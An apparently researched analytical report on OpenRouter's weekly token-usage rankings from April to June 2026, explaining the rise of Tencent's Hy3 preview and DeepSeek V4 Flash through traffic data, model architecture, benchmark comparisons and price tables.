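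MiMo-V2-Pro is unusual because its traffic began to fall before Qwen's. It processed 4.79 trillion tokens in the seven days to about 2 April but only 3.08 trillion in the calendar week to 5 April. Both periods include 30 March to 2 April, so the model must have processed 1.71 trillion more tokens on 27 to 29 March than on 3 to 5 April. At its average rate for the earlier period, that is a drop of about 80% within days. Coinlive's growth rate for the model implies a similarly low level the next week, about 0.6 trillion tokens in total. Many users may have switched to the free Qwen3.6 Plus, which appeared on 2 April. The end of a free offer inside an agent app, like the ones M2.5 had in February, would also cause a sudden drop. Either explanation implies that these users strongly preferred free models.

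New American models had little to do with the change in the lead. Charted American traffic rose by 1.88 trillion tokens between the two weeks, but the number of chart places not held by Chinese models also rose, from three to five. If American models held all of these, their total grew because two more models were counted, while their average fell from 1.01 trillion tokens to 0.98 trillion. Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.7 reached 1.17 trillion tokens on the leaderboard of about 28 April, up 180% in a week. It therefore had only about 0.4 trillion the week before, when American models were already ahead, though it may have helped them stay there.

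Most of the lost traffic did not go to competitors. Traffic to the charted Chinese models fell by 8.5 trillion tokens, while the total for the whole service fell by 6.4 trillion. OpenClaw seems to account for much of this drop. It processed 822 billion tokens on a day in early April and 307 billion on a day in late April, which would be a difference of 3.6 trillion over a week if those days were typical. Traffic from its competitor Hermes Agent tripled over the same period but offset only a quarter of that loss. People who had let an agent run continuously on a free model apparently ran it less or stopped once they had to pay.

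It's doubtful that American models were ahead on OpenRouter as a whole. More than half of the tokens in the week of 13 to 19 April went to models outside the top nine, which the newspaper didn't count. Open-weight models handled 48.4% of that week's tokens, or about 10 trillion, more than twice the total for the Chinese models on the chart. Some of those open-weight models were American, but if most were Chinese, as the earlier data suggest, Chinese models may have kept the overall lead despite losing it on the chart.

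## Late April to mid-May 2026: Tencent's Hy3 preview in first place

Chinese models retook the lead on OpenRouter's chart in the week of 27 April to 3 May 2026, mostly because of Tencent's Hy3 preview, released on 23 April. It accounted for at least three-quarters of the 3.6 trillion tokens that the charted Chinese models gained that week. It stayed in first place for three weeks. Few developers seemed to be discussing it, though, and it is still unclear who sent it so much text.

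### A mid-sized model with middling scores

Hy3 preview has 295 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, according to Tencent's page for it on the download site Hugging Face. Only 21 billion of them, about 7%, are active for any one token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its parameters sit in separate blocks called experts. A small selector inside the model picks eight of the 192 experts for each token. Using fewer parameters per token keeps the running cost down, but the servers must still hold all 295 billion in memory, and Tencent recommends eight GPUs with a large memory.

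Hy3 preview's context window is 256,000 tokens, about a quarter of what MiMo-V2-Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus accept. Tencent (2026) wrote in its launch statement that the model could reliably run agent tasks of up to 495 steps. The agent in the earlier ten-step example would fill this window after fewer than 130 steps, so a 495-step task must have shorter steps or use an agent that discards part of the conversation.

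Hy3 preview scored lower than Chinese competitors on SWE-bench Verified. Its Hugging Face page lists 74.4%. MiniMax M2.5, released two months earlier, had scored 80.2%, and a blogger on dev.to gives 79.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model of similar size. The detailed comparison on Tencent's page compares Hy3 preview with Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.5, all from 2025 or earlier, and covers only the base models, before any training to follow instructions. In that comparison, Hy3 preview leads on mathematics and is slightly behind on general knowledge.

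Outside testers on Hacker News (2026), a forum for programmers, were lukewarm. One user who maintains several benchmarks reported results from four, on which the model's best rank was 10th of 36 and its worst was 60th of 81, on a word puzzle. Another, who had used it at length for coding, found that it got stuck in loops and made unrequested edits more often than a model small enough to run at home.

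Anyone could download Hy3 preview, but the licence limited its use. Tencent (2025) excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea from the licence of a related image model. Hy3 preview probably had a similar exclusion, because VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size* reports that the finished Hy3, released in July, dropped geographical restrictions that had hindered adoption. Such a limit would be awkward for a host with customers worldwide, and SiliconFlow remained the model's only host on OpenRouter. Tencent's managers told analysts in May that its own cloud business was short of GPUs for outside customers.

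### Three weeks at the top

Tencent offered the model free on OpenRouter for two weeks, until 8 May. Traffic to the paid version began almost immediately afterward. Most published totals for these weeks cover only the free version or only the paid one.

| Period (2026) | Version counted | Tokens (trillions) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–26 April | Free | 0.34* | 經濟通 |
| 27 April–3 May | Free | 3.03 | 經濟通 |
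| 4–10 May | Free | 2.68 | 陳 |
| 5–11 May | Free and paid | 3.37 | OpenRouter |
| One week in mid-May | Paid | 2.76 | dev.to |
| 11–17 May | Paid | about 2.7* | National Business Daily |
| 15–21 June | Paid | 3.63 | 宋 |

An asterisk marks a number derived from a growth rate.

Hy3 preview's 3.03 trillion tokens in the first full week were 12.7% of all OpenRouter traffic. 經濟通 puts the runner-up, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, at 1.28 trillion, but that number is probably wrong. 陳's report for the Taiwanese site 鉅亨網, *單週狂飆7.5%！全球AI大模型調用量連三週走漲 騰訊這款模型蟬聯冠軍 中國規模是美國2.11倍*, gives Kimi 1.61 trillion for the following week and reports an 11% fall, which implies about 1.8 trillion the week before. Hy3 preview was well ahead on either figure.

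Hy3 preview's traffic rose by about 17% in the week of 4 to 10 May, to about 3.5 trillion tokens across its free and paid versions. The same report gives a 12% fall, but its figure of 2.68 trillion covers only the free version, which stopped on Friday 8 May. The leaderboard of 12 May showed 1.3 trillion tokens for the paid version, nearly all from 9, 10 and 11 May, so the paid version must have processed close to 0.9 trillion over that weekend.

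The opposite error affects the next week. The National Business Daily reported in a headline of 18 May, listed among the related articles under 宋 (2026), *18.81万亿Token！中国大模型周调用量连续八周领跑*, that Hy3 preview had risen 210% to take first place. A 210% rise in both versions' combined traffic would have brought it to about 11 trillion tokens, more than 40% of what all of OpenRouter had processed a week earlier, so the newspaper must have compared a full week of the paid version with its first weekend. That gives about 2.7 trillion tokens for 11 to 17 May, close to the 2.76 trillion reported on dev.to for roughly the same days. The model's total traffic therefore fell by about a quarter that week rather than tripling.

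The blogger on dev.to reports an even stranger growth rate, 153,299%. The rate is that high because it compares a normal week with the seven days before, when the paid version processed only about 1.8 billion tokens. The blogger instead attributes it to users returning once the paid version opened.

Hy3 preview's average daily traffic fell by about a fifth when charging began and was down a little over a quarter by the following week. The free version processed about 0.54 trillion tokens a day from 4 to 8 May. The paid version processed about 0.43 trillion a day from 9 to 11 May and 0.39 trillion a day over its first full week. MiMo-V2-Pro's traffic had fallen by about 80% within days in early April.

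DeepSeek V4 Flash took first place in the week of 18 May. Hy3 preview still handled more than 4 trillion tokens a week in early June and stayed in the top three until the middle of that month.

### Where Tencent's 15.4% comes from

On 6 May Tencent announced on X that Hy3 preview had processed 3.66 trillion tokens in a week, up 298%, with a market share of 15.4%. traeai's *腾讯Hy在X:发布两周后,Hy3预览版成为OpenRouter周排行榜第一名* (2026) reproduces the post. The calendar-week total published two days earlier was 3.03 trillion tokens, which works out to a 12.7% share.

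Both totals are correct for their dates. OpenRouter's leaderboard on 6 May covered 29 April to 5 May. Unlike the calendar week, this period left out 27 and 28 April, when the model's usage was still rising, and included 4 and 5 May, when it was near its peak. According to later leaderboard figures, the model processed about 1.1 trillion tokens on those two days in May. The totals differ by 0.6 trillion, so it must have processed about 0.5 trillion on the two days in April.

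The 15.4% and 12.7% shares are based on nearly the same total traffic. Dividing 3.66 trillion tokens by 0.154 gives 23.8 trillion for the whole service, compared with 23.9 trillion in the calendar week. The shares differ only because they cover different days.

Tencent kept citing the model's share from its best week. traeai's *Hy3预览版免费期结束 三项指标居首* reports that when the free period ended, Tencent posted that the model had reached a 15.4% share "during these two weeks". Over the two calendar weeks to 10 May, both versions together had a share of about 13%.

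### Max Woolf's investigation

In late May, the data scientist Max Woolf made the most careful attempt to explain the ranking. Woolf noticed that two models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Hy3 preview, were more than 50% ahead of Anthropic's Claude. Woolf knew DeepSeek V4 Flash to be fast, cheap and fairly good, but had never heard of Hy3 preview. Woolf searched Hacker News and Reddit and found little beyond discussion of the downloadable weights and one thread from the free period.

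Woolf tested Hy3 preview informally and judged it about as good as other Chinese models and clearly behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Price was a more plausible explanation for its lead than quality, since its list price was $0.066 per million input tokens, compared with $0.10 for V4 Flash. But V4 Flash was cheaper in practice when DeepSeek hosted it, because DeepSeek gave a very large discount for reused input.

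Woolf then looked for an app that had switched its users to the model, as had happened with an earlier model. In September 2025 the coding agent Kilo Code offered xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 for free, and that model rose quickly in the rankings. But for Hy3 preview, the five largest apps on OpenRouter's list accounted for less than 1% of activity.

Another oddity was that SiliconFlow had handled relatively little traffic on OpenRouter until Hy3 preview arrived, and then handled a great deal. The chart on its OpenRouter page also showed no large drop when the paid version replaced the free one. Woolf reasoned that people who got nothing out of the free model would have left once they had to pay, and that steady traffic over several weeks was either genuine or very expensive to fake.

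Woolf guessed that a single large app with no connection to Tencent was using Hy3 preview to process data, and not only for coding.

The app figure is less conclusive than it looks. *Usage charts for my LLM tool against OpenRouter* (Willison, 2025) explains that OpenRouter credits an app only if its requests include optional headers with its name and address. "Under 1%" therefore means that nearly all requests came from outside the five leading apps, mostly without a public name attached. They could have come from one company's data pipeline or from ten thousand private scripts. The figure is still unusually low. If the 922 billion tokens of the ten largest apps on 12 May were a daily total, as seems likely, those apps had about a quarter of OpenRouter's traffic.

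Tencent's post of 6 May names Hermes Agent, Claude Code, Kilo Code, OpenClaw and Cline as the top apps for Hy3 preview. The post gives no token counts, and an app can lead the list with a fraction of a percent of the traffic, so the list doesn't show how widely agent users adopted the model. The dates also differ, because Tencent described the free version and Woolf the paid one. Agent users may have left on 8 May while somebody else stayed. If so, they cannot have been most of the traffic unless a new customer replaced them within hours, because the total fell by only about a quarter.

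### What Tencent told investors

Tencent included the ranking in its quarterly results a week after the post on X. *Significant Progress in Hy Capabilities and Productivity AI Agents* (2026) quotes Ma Huateng, the chairman and chief executive, as saying that the model had been "top ranked in OpenRouter token measurements since April 28". In *TCEHY Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Tencent's president, Martin Lau, added that the model had kept its lead after the free period.

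A chart in Tencent's results presentation (2026) ranks the ten most-used models from 23 April to 12 May. Hy3 preview is first with 7.7 trillion tokens, ahead of Kimi K2.6 with 5.0 trillion and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 4.0 trillion. Based on the weekly totals above, about 6 trillion of the 7.7 trillion came from the free version. That leaves roughly 1.65 trillion for the four paid days from 9 to 12 May, or 0.41 trillion a day. DeepSeek V4 Flash processed about 0.24 trillion a day in mid-May, so Lau's claim was correct, though it rested on four days of data.

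Tencent's other claims are harder to check. The presentation calls Hy3 preview a leading reasoning model in China and cites human ratings from Tencent's own coding and office agents. According to Dolphin Research's *Tencent (Trans)* (2026), Lau said that 131 internal products used the model and that total usage was at least ten times that of its predecessor, Hy2. gmt8press' *Tencent Huanyuan* reports a 16.5-fold rise in Tencent's coding and agent products. These numbers mostly describe use inside Tencent, which did not need to go through OpenRouter, so they don't help explain the ranking.

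When asked on the call how Tencent measures the return on its AI spending, its managers said that for new AI products they look at the base model's intelligence and the number of tokens consumed, which gives the company a reason to care about its OpenRouter ranking.

### Who was using it?

Price must partly explain Hy3 preview's popularity. SiliconFlow charged $0.066 per million input tokens and $0.26 per million output tokens, little more than a third of Tencent Cloud's starting price for input and less than half its price for output. Some customers could not or would not send text to DeepSeek's servers in China, so V4 Flash's lowest price was irrelevant to them. But if price were the only reason, users of the well-known agents, who often complain about costs, should have chosen Hy3 preview too, and those agents hardly appear in the figures.

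Habit from the free period would explain why the traffic stayed, but it less easily explains how fast the traffic moved. The free version had a separate address on OpenRouter, so unless OpenRouter redirected the requests, every customer had to change the model's name and have credit in their account. About four-fifths of the traffic moved to the paid version over a single weekend. A few large customers whose staff had prepared for the date could do that more easily than thousands of hobbyists. This doesn't prove that large customers were responsible, because MiniMax M2.5 also kept about 70% of its peak traffic after its free offers ended, and Kilo Code's users could continue just by clicking.

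The blogger on dev.to drew a bolder conclusion. The blogger had dismissed Hy3 preview as a marketing stunt during the free weeks, but withdrew that verdict in mid-May and now treats any surge that outlasts a free offer as validation. Such a surge shows that somebody will pay, but not how many people will.

A single bulk customer fits the missing app names, the lack of discussion and the quick switch to the paid version. The volume is also plausible for one customer. Hy3 preview's 0.39 trillion tokens a day were less than half of what OpenClaw used on one day in early April. On Hacker News, a solo developer reported sending almost two billion tokens a day from one small business, and about 200 such businesses would match Hy3 preview's volume. An OpenRouter co-founder wrote in the same discussion that a very large app often accounts for much of a model's volume, but stressed that this was a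 general remark and not about Hy3 preview. Input made up 98% of the traffic, which is not evidence either way because both data processing and agents produce such a high share.

Another commenter suspected artificial traffic. With only one host, someone could pay OpenRouter for requests, OpenRouter would pay SiliconFlow, and SiliconFlow or Tencent would cover the original bill. Nobody has produced evidence of this. Tencent could afford it, although Woolf objected that it would be very expensive. At list prices, 2.76 trillion tokens with 98% input cost about $193,000, and perhaps $106,000 after discounts for reused input, while Tencent spent about $1.6 billion on sales and marketing in the first quarter. A stronger objection is that the traffic occupied real servers and was still above 3.6 trillion tokens a week in mid-June, more than a month after the results. In *Hy3* (andai, 2026), a Hacker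 News discussion from July, users of the preview complained of rate limits, errors and slow replies, which suggests that the host was short of capacity and had little reason to fill its machines with fake requests.

By then the preview had dropped to eighth or ninth place. In late August its successor, Hy4 preview, reached trillions of tokens within days of release, and commenters on Hacker News again suspected paid exposure, again without evidence. A large customer already used to Tencent's models would explain the repeated surge about as well as a promotion would.

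The most likely explanation seems to be one or a few bulk buyers attracted by the price. OpenRouter already has the data to confirm this or rule it out.

| Data | Many customers (price or habit) | One bulk customer | Artificial traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that spent at least $100 on the model | Hundreds or thousands | One or a few | One or a few, or many opened at the same time |
| Accounts that used both the free and the paid version | Many | The same large one | Possibly the same ones |
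| Traffic by hour | Rises and falls with working hours | Depends on the app | Probably flat |
| Subjects in the sampled requests | Varied | Narrow, if it processes one kind of data | Repetitive or meaningless |
| Who ultimately paid | Unrelated customers | One unrelated company | Tencent, SiliconFlow or a partner |

Woolf suggested the $100 threshold in the Hacker News discussion after the programmer Simon Willison complained that the rankings don't show how many users a model has. The co-founder agreed that OpenRouter should publish something like this, but asked whether an app like the code editor Cursor would count as one user or as millions. Willison said one, because one company had chosen the model for everybody else. Another commenter thought such a choice might mean more than thousands of casual ones, since a competent team had presumably tested the alternatives first.

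## Mid-May 2026: DeepSeek V4 Flash becomes the most-used model

DeepSeek V4 Flash took first place from Hy3 preview in the week of 18 to 24 May. Its success is easier to explain than Hy3 preview's, because it came from a famous company, cost little and was available from many hosts. DeepSeek released it and the larger V4 Pro on 24 April, a day after Hy3 preview appeared. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Flagship AI Model a Year After Breakthrough* (2026) reported that the company called V4 the most powerful open-source platform. Other reactions were less enthusiastic. Trivium China's *DeepSeek's latest model underwhelms* (2026) judged that V4 clearly lagged behind the leading American models and might not even beat the best Chinese ones.

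### Why V4 Flash is cheap to run

V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, slightly fewer than Hy3 preview, and uses 13 billion of them for each token, according to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion and uses 49 billion. DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, had 671 billion and used 37 billion.

Like Hy3 preview, both V4 models are mixtures of experts. Each of V4 Flash's 43 layers has 256 experts, six of which process any given token, plus one that processes every token. For short texts, computation depends mostly on the number of active parameters, so V4 Flash should need about a third as much as V3.2. The dimensions in the technical report imply that the selectable experts hold about 277 billion of the 284 billion parameters. DeepSeek stores those 277 billion at four bits each, so they take up about 139 gigabytes.

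The other large saving is in how the model handles long texts. A language model keeps a key-value cache, which stores a set of numbers for each token it has read. For each new token, a process called attention finds what is relevant in the cache. In the standard design, both the cache and the work per token grow with the length of the text. That makes agents expensive to run, because their conversations get longer at every step.

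Most of V4 Flash's layers alternate between two kinds of attention that use less computation than standard attention. One kind merges every four tokens into one cache entry. A small scoring component then ranks the entries by relevance to the new token, and the layer reads only the top 512. The other kind merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries. Both also read the most recent 128 tokens uncompressed, because nearby text usually matters most.

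V4 Flash accepts up to a million tokens of context. At that length, a standard layer would read a million entries for each new token. A layer of the first kind stores 250,000 entries and reads 512 of them, and a layer of the second kind stores about 7,800 and reads them all. The scoring component still checks all 250,000 entries, but it uses very low-precision arithmetic.

DeepSeek estimates that at this length V4 Flash needs 10% of V3.2's computation per token and 7% of its cache memory. V4 Pro needs 27% and 10%. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* adds that the cache is about 2% of the size it would be in a common attention design. At 7% of V3.2's cache, a server could keep about 14 times as many long conversations in the same memory, which spreads the hardware cost over more customers.

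The savings on everyday requests are smaller. V3.2 accepts only 128,000 tokens, so it could not process the million-token input used in the comparison. The average OpenRouter request in late 2025 had about 6,000 input tokens. At that length, attention is a small part of the computation, and V4 Flash's advantage comes mainly from having fewer active parameters.

Agents also benefit because DeepSeek's servers keep the compressed cache entries on disk. When a request starts with text from an earlier one, the servers can load the entries for that text instead of computing them again. In the ten-step task described earlier, 117,000 of the 140,000 input tokens, or 84%, repeat earlier text. The uncompressed entries for recent tokens take up about eight times as much space as the compressed ones. If DeepSeek chooses not to store them, a server has to reprocess about the last 5,500 tokens (128 for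 each of the 43 layers), however long the conversation is. DeepSeek charges much less for input loaded from disk.

DeepSeek published V4 Flash under the MIT licence, which lets anyone run the model and sell access to it. That is probably why many providers host it on OpenRouter.

### From ninth place to first

V4 Flash entered OpenRouter's chart in ninth place in its first full week. 經濟通 reported that the model's use grew 344% that week, but the week before included only three days of traffic, so average daily use roughly doubled.

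| Week (2026) | V4 Flash (trillion tokens) | All traffic (trillion tokens) | V4 Flash's share | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–26 April | 0.16* | 22.0* | 0.7% | not on the chart |
| 27 April–3 May | 0.70 | 23.9 | 2.9% | 9th |
| 4–10 May | 0.82 to 1.36* | 25.7 | 3 to 5% | 3rd to 8th |
| 11–17 May | 2.07* | 26.9* | 7.7% | 2nd or lower |
| 18–24 May | 3.43 | 28.9 | 11.9% | 1st |
| 25–31 May | 3.10* | 31.8* | 9.7% | 1st |
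| 1–7 June | 3.69 | 36.1 | 10.2% | 1st |
| 8–14 June | 4.41* | 44.6* | 9.9% | 1st |
| 15–21 June | 4.94 | 46.7 | 10.6% | 1st |

An asterisk marks a number derived from other published totals or growth rates. The range for 4 to 10 May is calculated from 陳's figures. Three DeepSeek models were on the chart, the lowest of the three being V4 Pro with 0.816 trillion tokens, and all of DeepSeek's models together had 2.99 trillion.

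V4 Flash gained between 0.7 and 1.25 trillion tokens in the week of 11 to 17 May. Hy3 preview, which was no longer free, lost about 0.8 trillion that week. Some of its users may have moved to V4 Flash once they had to pay for either model. DeepSeek had also cut its prices around the start of May. OpenRouter publishes no data on users switching between models, so it is hard to tell how much each of these factors contributed.

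V4 Flash then took first place with 3.43 trillion tokens to Hy3 preview's 3.07 trillion, according to 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek詞元使用量冠全球 陸Token整體用量連四周超美*. Growth rates published by the National Business Daily on 8 June imply that its lead narrowed to about 2% a week later, in the last week of May, with about 3.10 trillion tokens to Hy3 preview's 3.03 trillion.

V4 Flash's share of all traffic peaked in its first week as the most-used model, then stayed at around 10%. Its growth in June, from 3.69 to 4.94 trillion tokens a week, therefore mostly reflected OpenRouter's overall growth. It also ranked first in the week of 27 July to 2 August, with 7.22 trillion tokens, according to 鍾's *突破7兆！DeepSeek V4 Flash單周調用量全球登頂*.

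DeepSeek became the most-used model maker a week before V4 Flash became the most-used model. The National Business Daily counted 1 to 7 June as DeepSeek's fourth consecutive week as the most-used maker, so its run began on 11 May, when Tencent's Hy3 preview was still the most-used model. DeepSeek had three models on the chart in early May, whereas nearly all of Tencent's traffic went to one. Describing DeepSeek as "on top since mid-May" is therefore accurate for the company but a few days too early for V4 Flash.

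The published totals also show where DeepSeek's new traffic went.

| DeepSeek's weekly tokens (trillions) | 27 April–3 May | 15–21 June |
|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash | 0.70 | 4.94 |
| V4 Pro | 0.41* | 2.53* |
| V3.2 and all other models | 1.25* | 1.18* |
| Total | 2.37* | 8.65 |

DeepSeek's older models lost almost no traffic. In 宋's figures for mid-June, the two V4 models account for 86.4% of DeepSeek's tokens, but V3.2's traffic had barely changed since April. V4 brought DeepSeek new traffic, either from other companies' models or from tasks that nobody had previously given to a model.

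### OpenRouter's analysis of DeepSeek's traffic

OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4 Is Earning Agentic Token Share* reaches a similar conclusion from the service's own logs, which cover more than 450 trillion tokens from 1 January to 14 June. DeepSeek had just under 10% of weekly tokens at the start of the year. Its share fell to 5% in February and March, then rose to nearly 20% by the start of June. The National Business Daily's totals give a similar figure of 18.7% for the first week of June.

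DeepSeek's use probably did not fall when its share dropped to 5%. In early April, V3.2 alone processed about 1.2 trillion tokens a week, roughly four times as many as all DeepSeek models together in late November 2025. Total traffic had grown faster, mainly because of agents, and people who ran agents were choosing other models.

To measure agentic traffic, OpenRouter classifies API keys, the secret codes that identify the account behind each request. It scores each key on seven weighted signals and labels it agentic, mixed or human. The signals include how often the model calls tools, the number of turns in a conversation and the time between requests. OpenRouter doesn't name the other four or publish the weights.

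OpenRouter puts all of a key's tokens into one class, even if the owner uses the key for different things. An agentic request uses about 15 times as many tokens as a human one, so a key with 1,000 chat requests and 100 agent requests would get 91% of its requests from people but 60% of its tokens from the agent. It isn't clear which pattern OpenRouter would treat as dominant. The classification is probably accurate enough to show large trends but not differences of a few percentage points.

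By this measure, agentic traffic overtook human traffic around 1 February. DeepSeek contributed little to this shift until V4. By the end of May, V4 Flash handled 70% of DeepSeek's agentic tokens, while people who used DeepSeek's models directly mostly stayed with V3.2. This fits the older models' nearly constant traffic in the table above and V4 Flash's 55% share of all DeepSeek tokens in early June, well below its share of agentic tokens.

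The growth came from several kinds of customers. By early June, DeepSeek models were handling nearly a third of the tokens from hobbyists, whose usage is mostly roleplay, chat and personal agents. Large organisations and companies built around AI also sent DeepSeek much more traffic than they had in January.

OpenRouter calls V4 the first DeepSeek model "sufficient for agentic workloads", based on customer usage rather than a test. V4 was also cheap and had eight times the context window of V3.2, so the rise in agentic use alone can't show that better quality caused it.

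### How far behind the best models it was

V4 Flash scored well below the best models of the time in independent tests. On the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks, V4 Flash scored 47 at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 42 for V3.2 and 52 for V4 Pro (*DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models*, 2026). Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 54, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led with 60.

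V4 Flash did worse at agent work than its popularity for such work would suggest. On a test of realistic office tasks, it had a rating of 1388, compared with 1514 for MiniMax M2.7 and 1554 for V4 Pro. If the ratings work like those in chess, M2.7 would produce a better result than V4 Flash about two times out of three.

V4 Flash also rarely declined questions it couldn't answer correctly. In Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, it answered about 37% of questions correctly. On the rest, it gave a wrong answer 96% of the time instead of declining, which the firm calls the hallucination rate. V4 Pro's rate was 94%. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that an updated V4 Flash, released at the end of July, had a rate of 84% with the same accuracy. Such a model is risky as a source of facts, though an agent that edits code can catch some of the errors if it runs tests or opens the relevant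 file.

Part of the weakness comes from V4 Flash's size, since a model with fewer parameters has less room to store facts. On one set of factual questions in DeepSeek's technical report, the base version of V4 Flash scored 30%, while the base version of V4 Pro scored 55%. The report rates V4 Flash as comparable to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro in reasoning when given enough time to think, but behind V4 Pro on the harder agent tasks.

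The most detailed outside evaluation covers V4 Pro, not V4 Flash. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published it on 1 May and estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5 from August 2025. CAISI also found V4 Pro to be the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated.

CAISI's estimate rests on a method from school testing, in which a student's ability and each question's difficulty are estimated together. The probability that model $i$ solves task $j$ is

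$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $\delta_j$ is the task's difficulty and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance.

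The gap varied greatly between tests.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, non-public) | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, non-public) | 79% | 46% |
| Computer security (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

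V4 Pro nearly kept up on the well-known public tests and fell far behind on the others. CAISI noted that V4 Pro would match models only two months old if judged by DeepSeek's published results. One explanation is that developers tune their models, deliberately or not, towards tests whose questions they can see. DeepSeek also chose which results to publish, whereas CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing any scores. A mistake in CAISI's setup is less likely, because CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond. But outsiders can't check PortBench, since CAISI built it and keeps the tasks private.

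Other estimates of the gap from that spring were smaller, at three to six months. The research group Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model with the best closed models on each day from 1 January to 28 May and found an average lag of four months. That method counts an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better. The average lag rises to six months if the open model has to score higher. Epoch AI warns that either figure may be too low, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. Its index also had no score for V4 Pro or V4 Flash. For the years 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI put Chinese models an average of seven months behind American ones, ranging from four to 14 months.

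| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro's reasoning with the best closed models | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight with best closed models | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese with best American models | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | V4 Pro with the best American models | about 8 months |

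CAISI's figure is probably the best guide for V4 Pro because CAISI used private tests. V4 Flash must have been further behind on most tasks, though nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many months behind it was.

It is less clear whether the gap was growing or shrinking. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) shows the best open-weight model six points behind the best closed one at the end of April, down from 13 points a year earlier. But those scores are averages, and the differences on hard material were large. On research-level physics problems, the three best open-weight models solved 4 to 12%, while GPT-5.5 solved 27%. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* suggests that the gap may be widening.

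### How a weaker model could lead the ranking

For many tasks, eight months' difference doesn't matter. An agent that sorts email or searches files for a function needs a model that nearly always gets these steps right, and a better model adds little. V4 Flash seems to have been good enough for much of this work. Developers can send the difficult steps to a more expensive model, but routine steps produce most of the tokens because there are far more of them.

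The comparison with V4 Pro supports this. Both models come from DeepSeek and have the same release date, licence and context window. V4 Pro is better on nearly every test, but V4 Flash processed almost twice as many tokens in mid-June. Developers who were willing to use a Chinese open-weight model mostly picked the cheaper and faster version.

V4 Flash produces very long answers, so the cost of a whole test run is a better comparison than the price per token. It generated 240 million output tokens on the Intelligence Index, 50 million more than V4 Pro. Even so, the run cost $113, compared with $1,071 for V4 Pro and $4,811 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

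V4 Flash's weaknesses may have raised its token count, since a model that makes mistakes needs more steps to finish the same task. OpenRouter doesn't record whether a task succeeded, so we don't know how much this added to the model's total.

DeepSeek V4 Flash also ranked first with only about a tenth of all tokens. Many of the rest went to stronger American models, which cost customers far more per token. OpenRouter notes that DeepSeek's share of spending did not rise nearly as sharply as its share of tokens.

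Customers could also have chosen a cheap American model of similar ability. CAISI rated OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini at 749, close to V4 Pro's 800, and compared what each model cost on tasks that both solved. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Its price advantage was therefore modest. V4 Flash had a much lower list price than GPT-5.4 mini, at $0.14 per million input tokens against $0.75.

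## How large the price gap was in May 2026

In May 2026, GPT-5.5 cost 36 times as much as V4 Flash per token of new input, 107 times as much per token of output, and 179 times as much per token of input that the server had already processed, which makes up most of an agent's traffic. But V4 Flash was an extreme case. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, also among the most-used Chinese models, cost more than several small American models.

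### List prices and the cuts of April and May

Most of the prices below come from the companies' own lists: DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, OpenAI's *API Pricing*, Anthropic's *Pricing*, Xiaomi's *API Pricing* (2026), and Google's and Kimi's price pages. The DeepSeek models' launch prices come from Apidog's *DeepSeek V4 API Pricing*.

| Model | Cached input | New input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
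| DeepSeek V4 Flash, at launch | 0.028 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, from late April | 0.0028 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, at launch | 0.145* | 1.74 | 3.48 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, from late April | 0.0036 | 0.435 | 0.87 |
| Hy3 preview (from SiliconFlow) | 0.029 | 0.066 | 0.26 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 4.00 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro, until 26 May | 0.20 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro, from 27 May | 0.0036 | 0.435 | 0.87 |
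| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.025 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.05 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.20 | 2.00 | 12.00 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.075 | 0.75 | 4.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.30 | 3.00 | 15.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 25.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 30.00 |

Prices are in dollars per million tokens. The asterisk marks a price calculated backwards from DeepSeek's later cuts. Some companies charge more for long requests. For example, OpenAI doubles GPT-5.5's input price above 272,000 tokens, and Google doubles Gemini 3.1 Pro's above 200,000.

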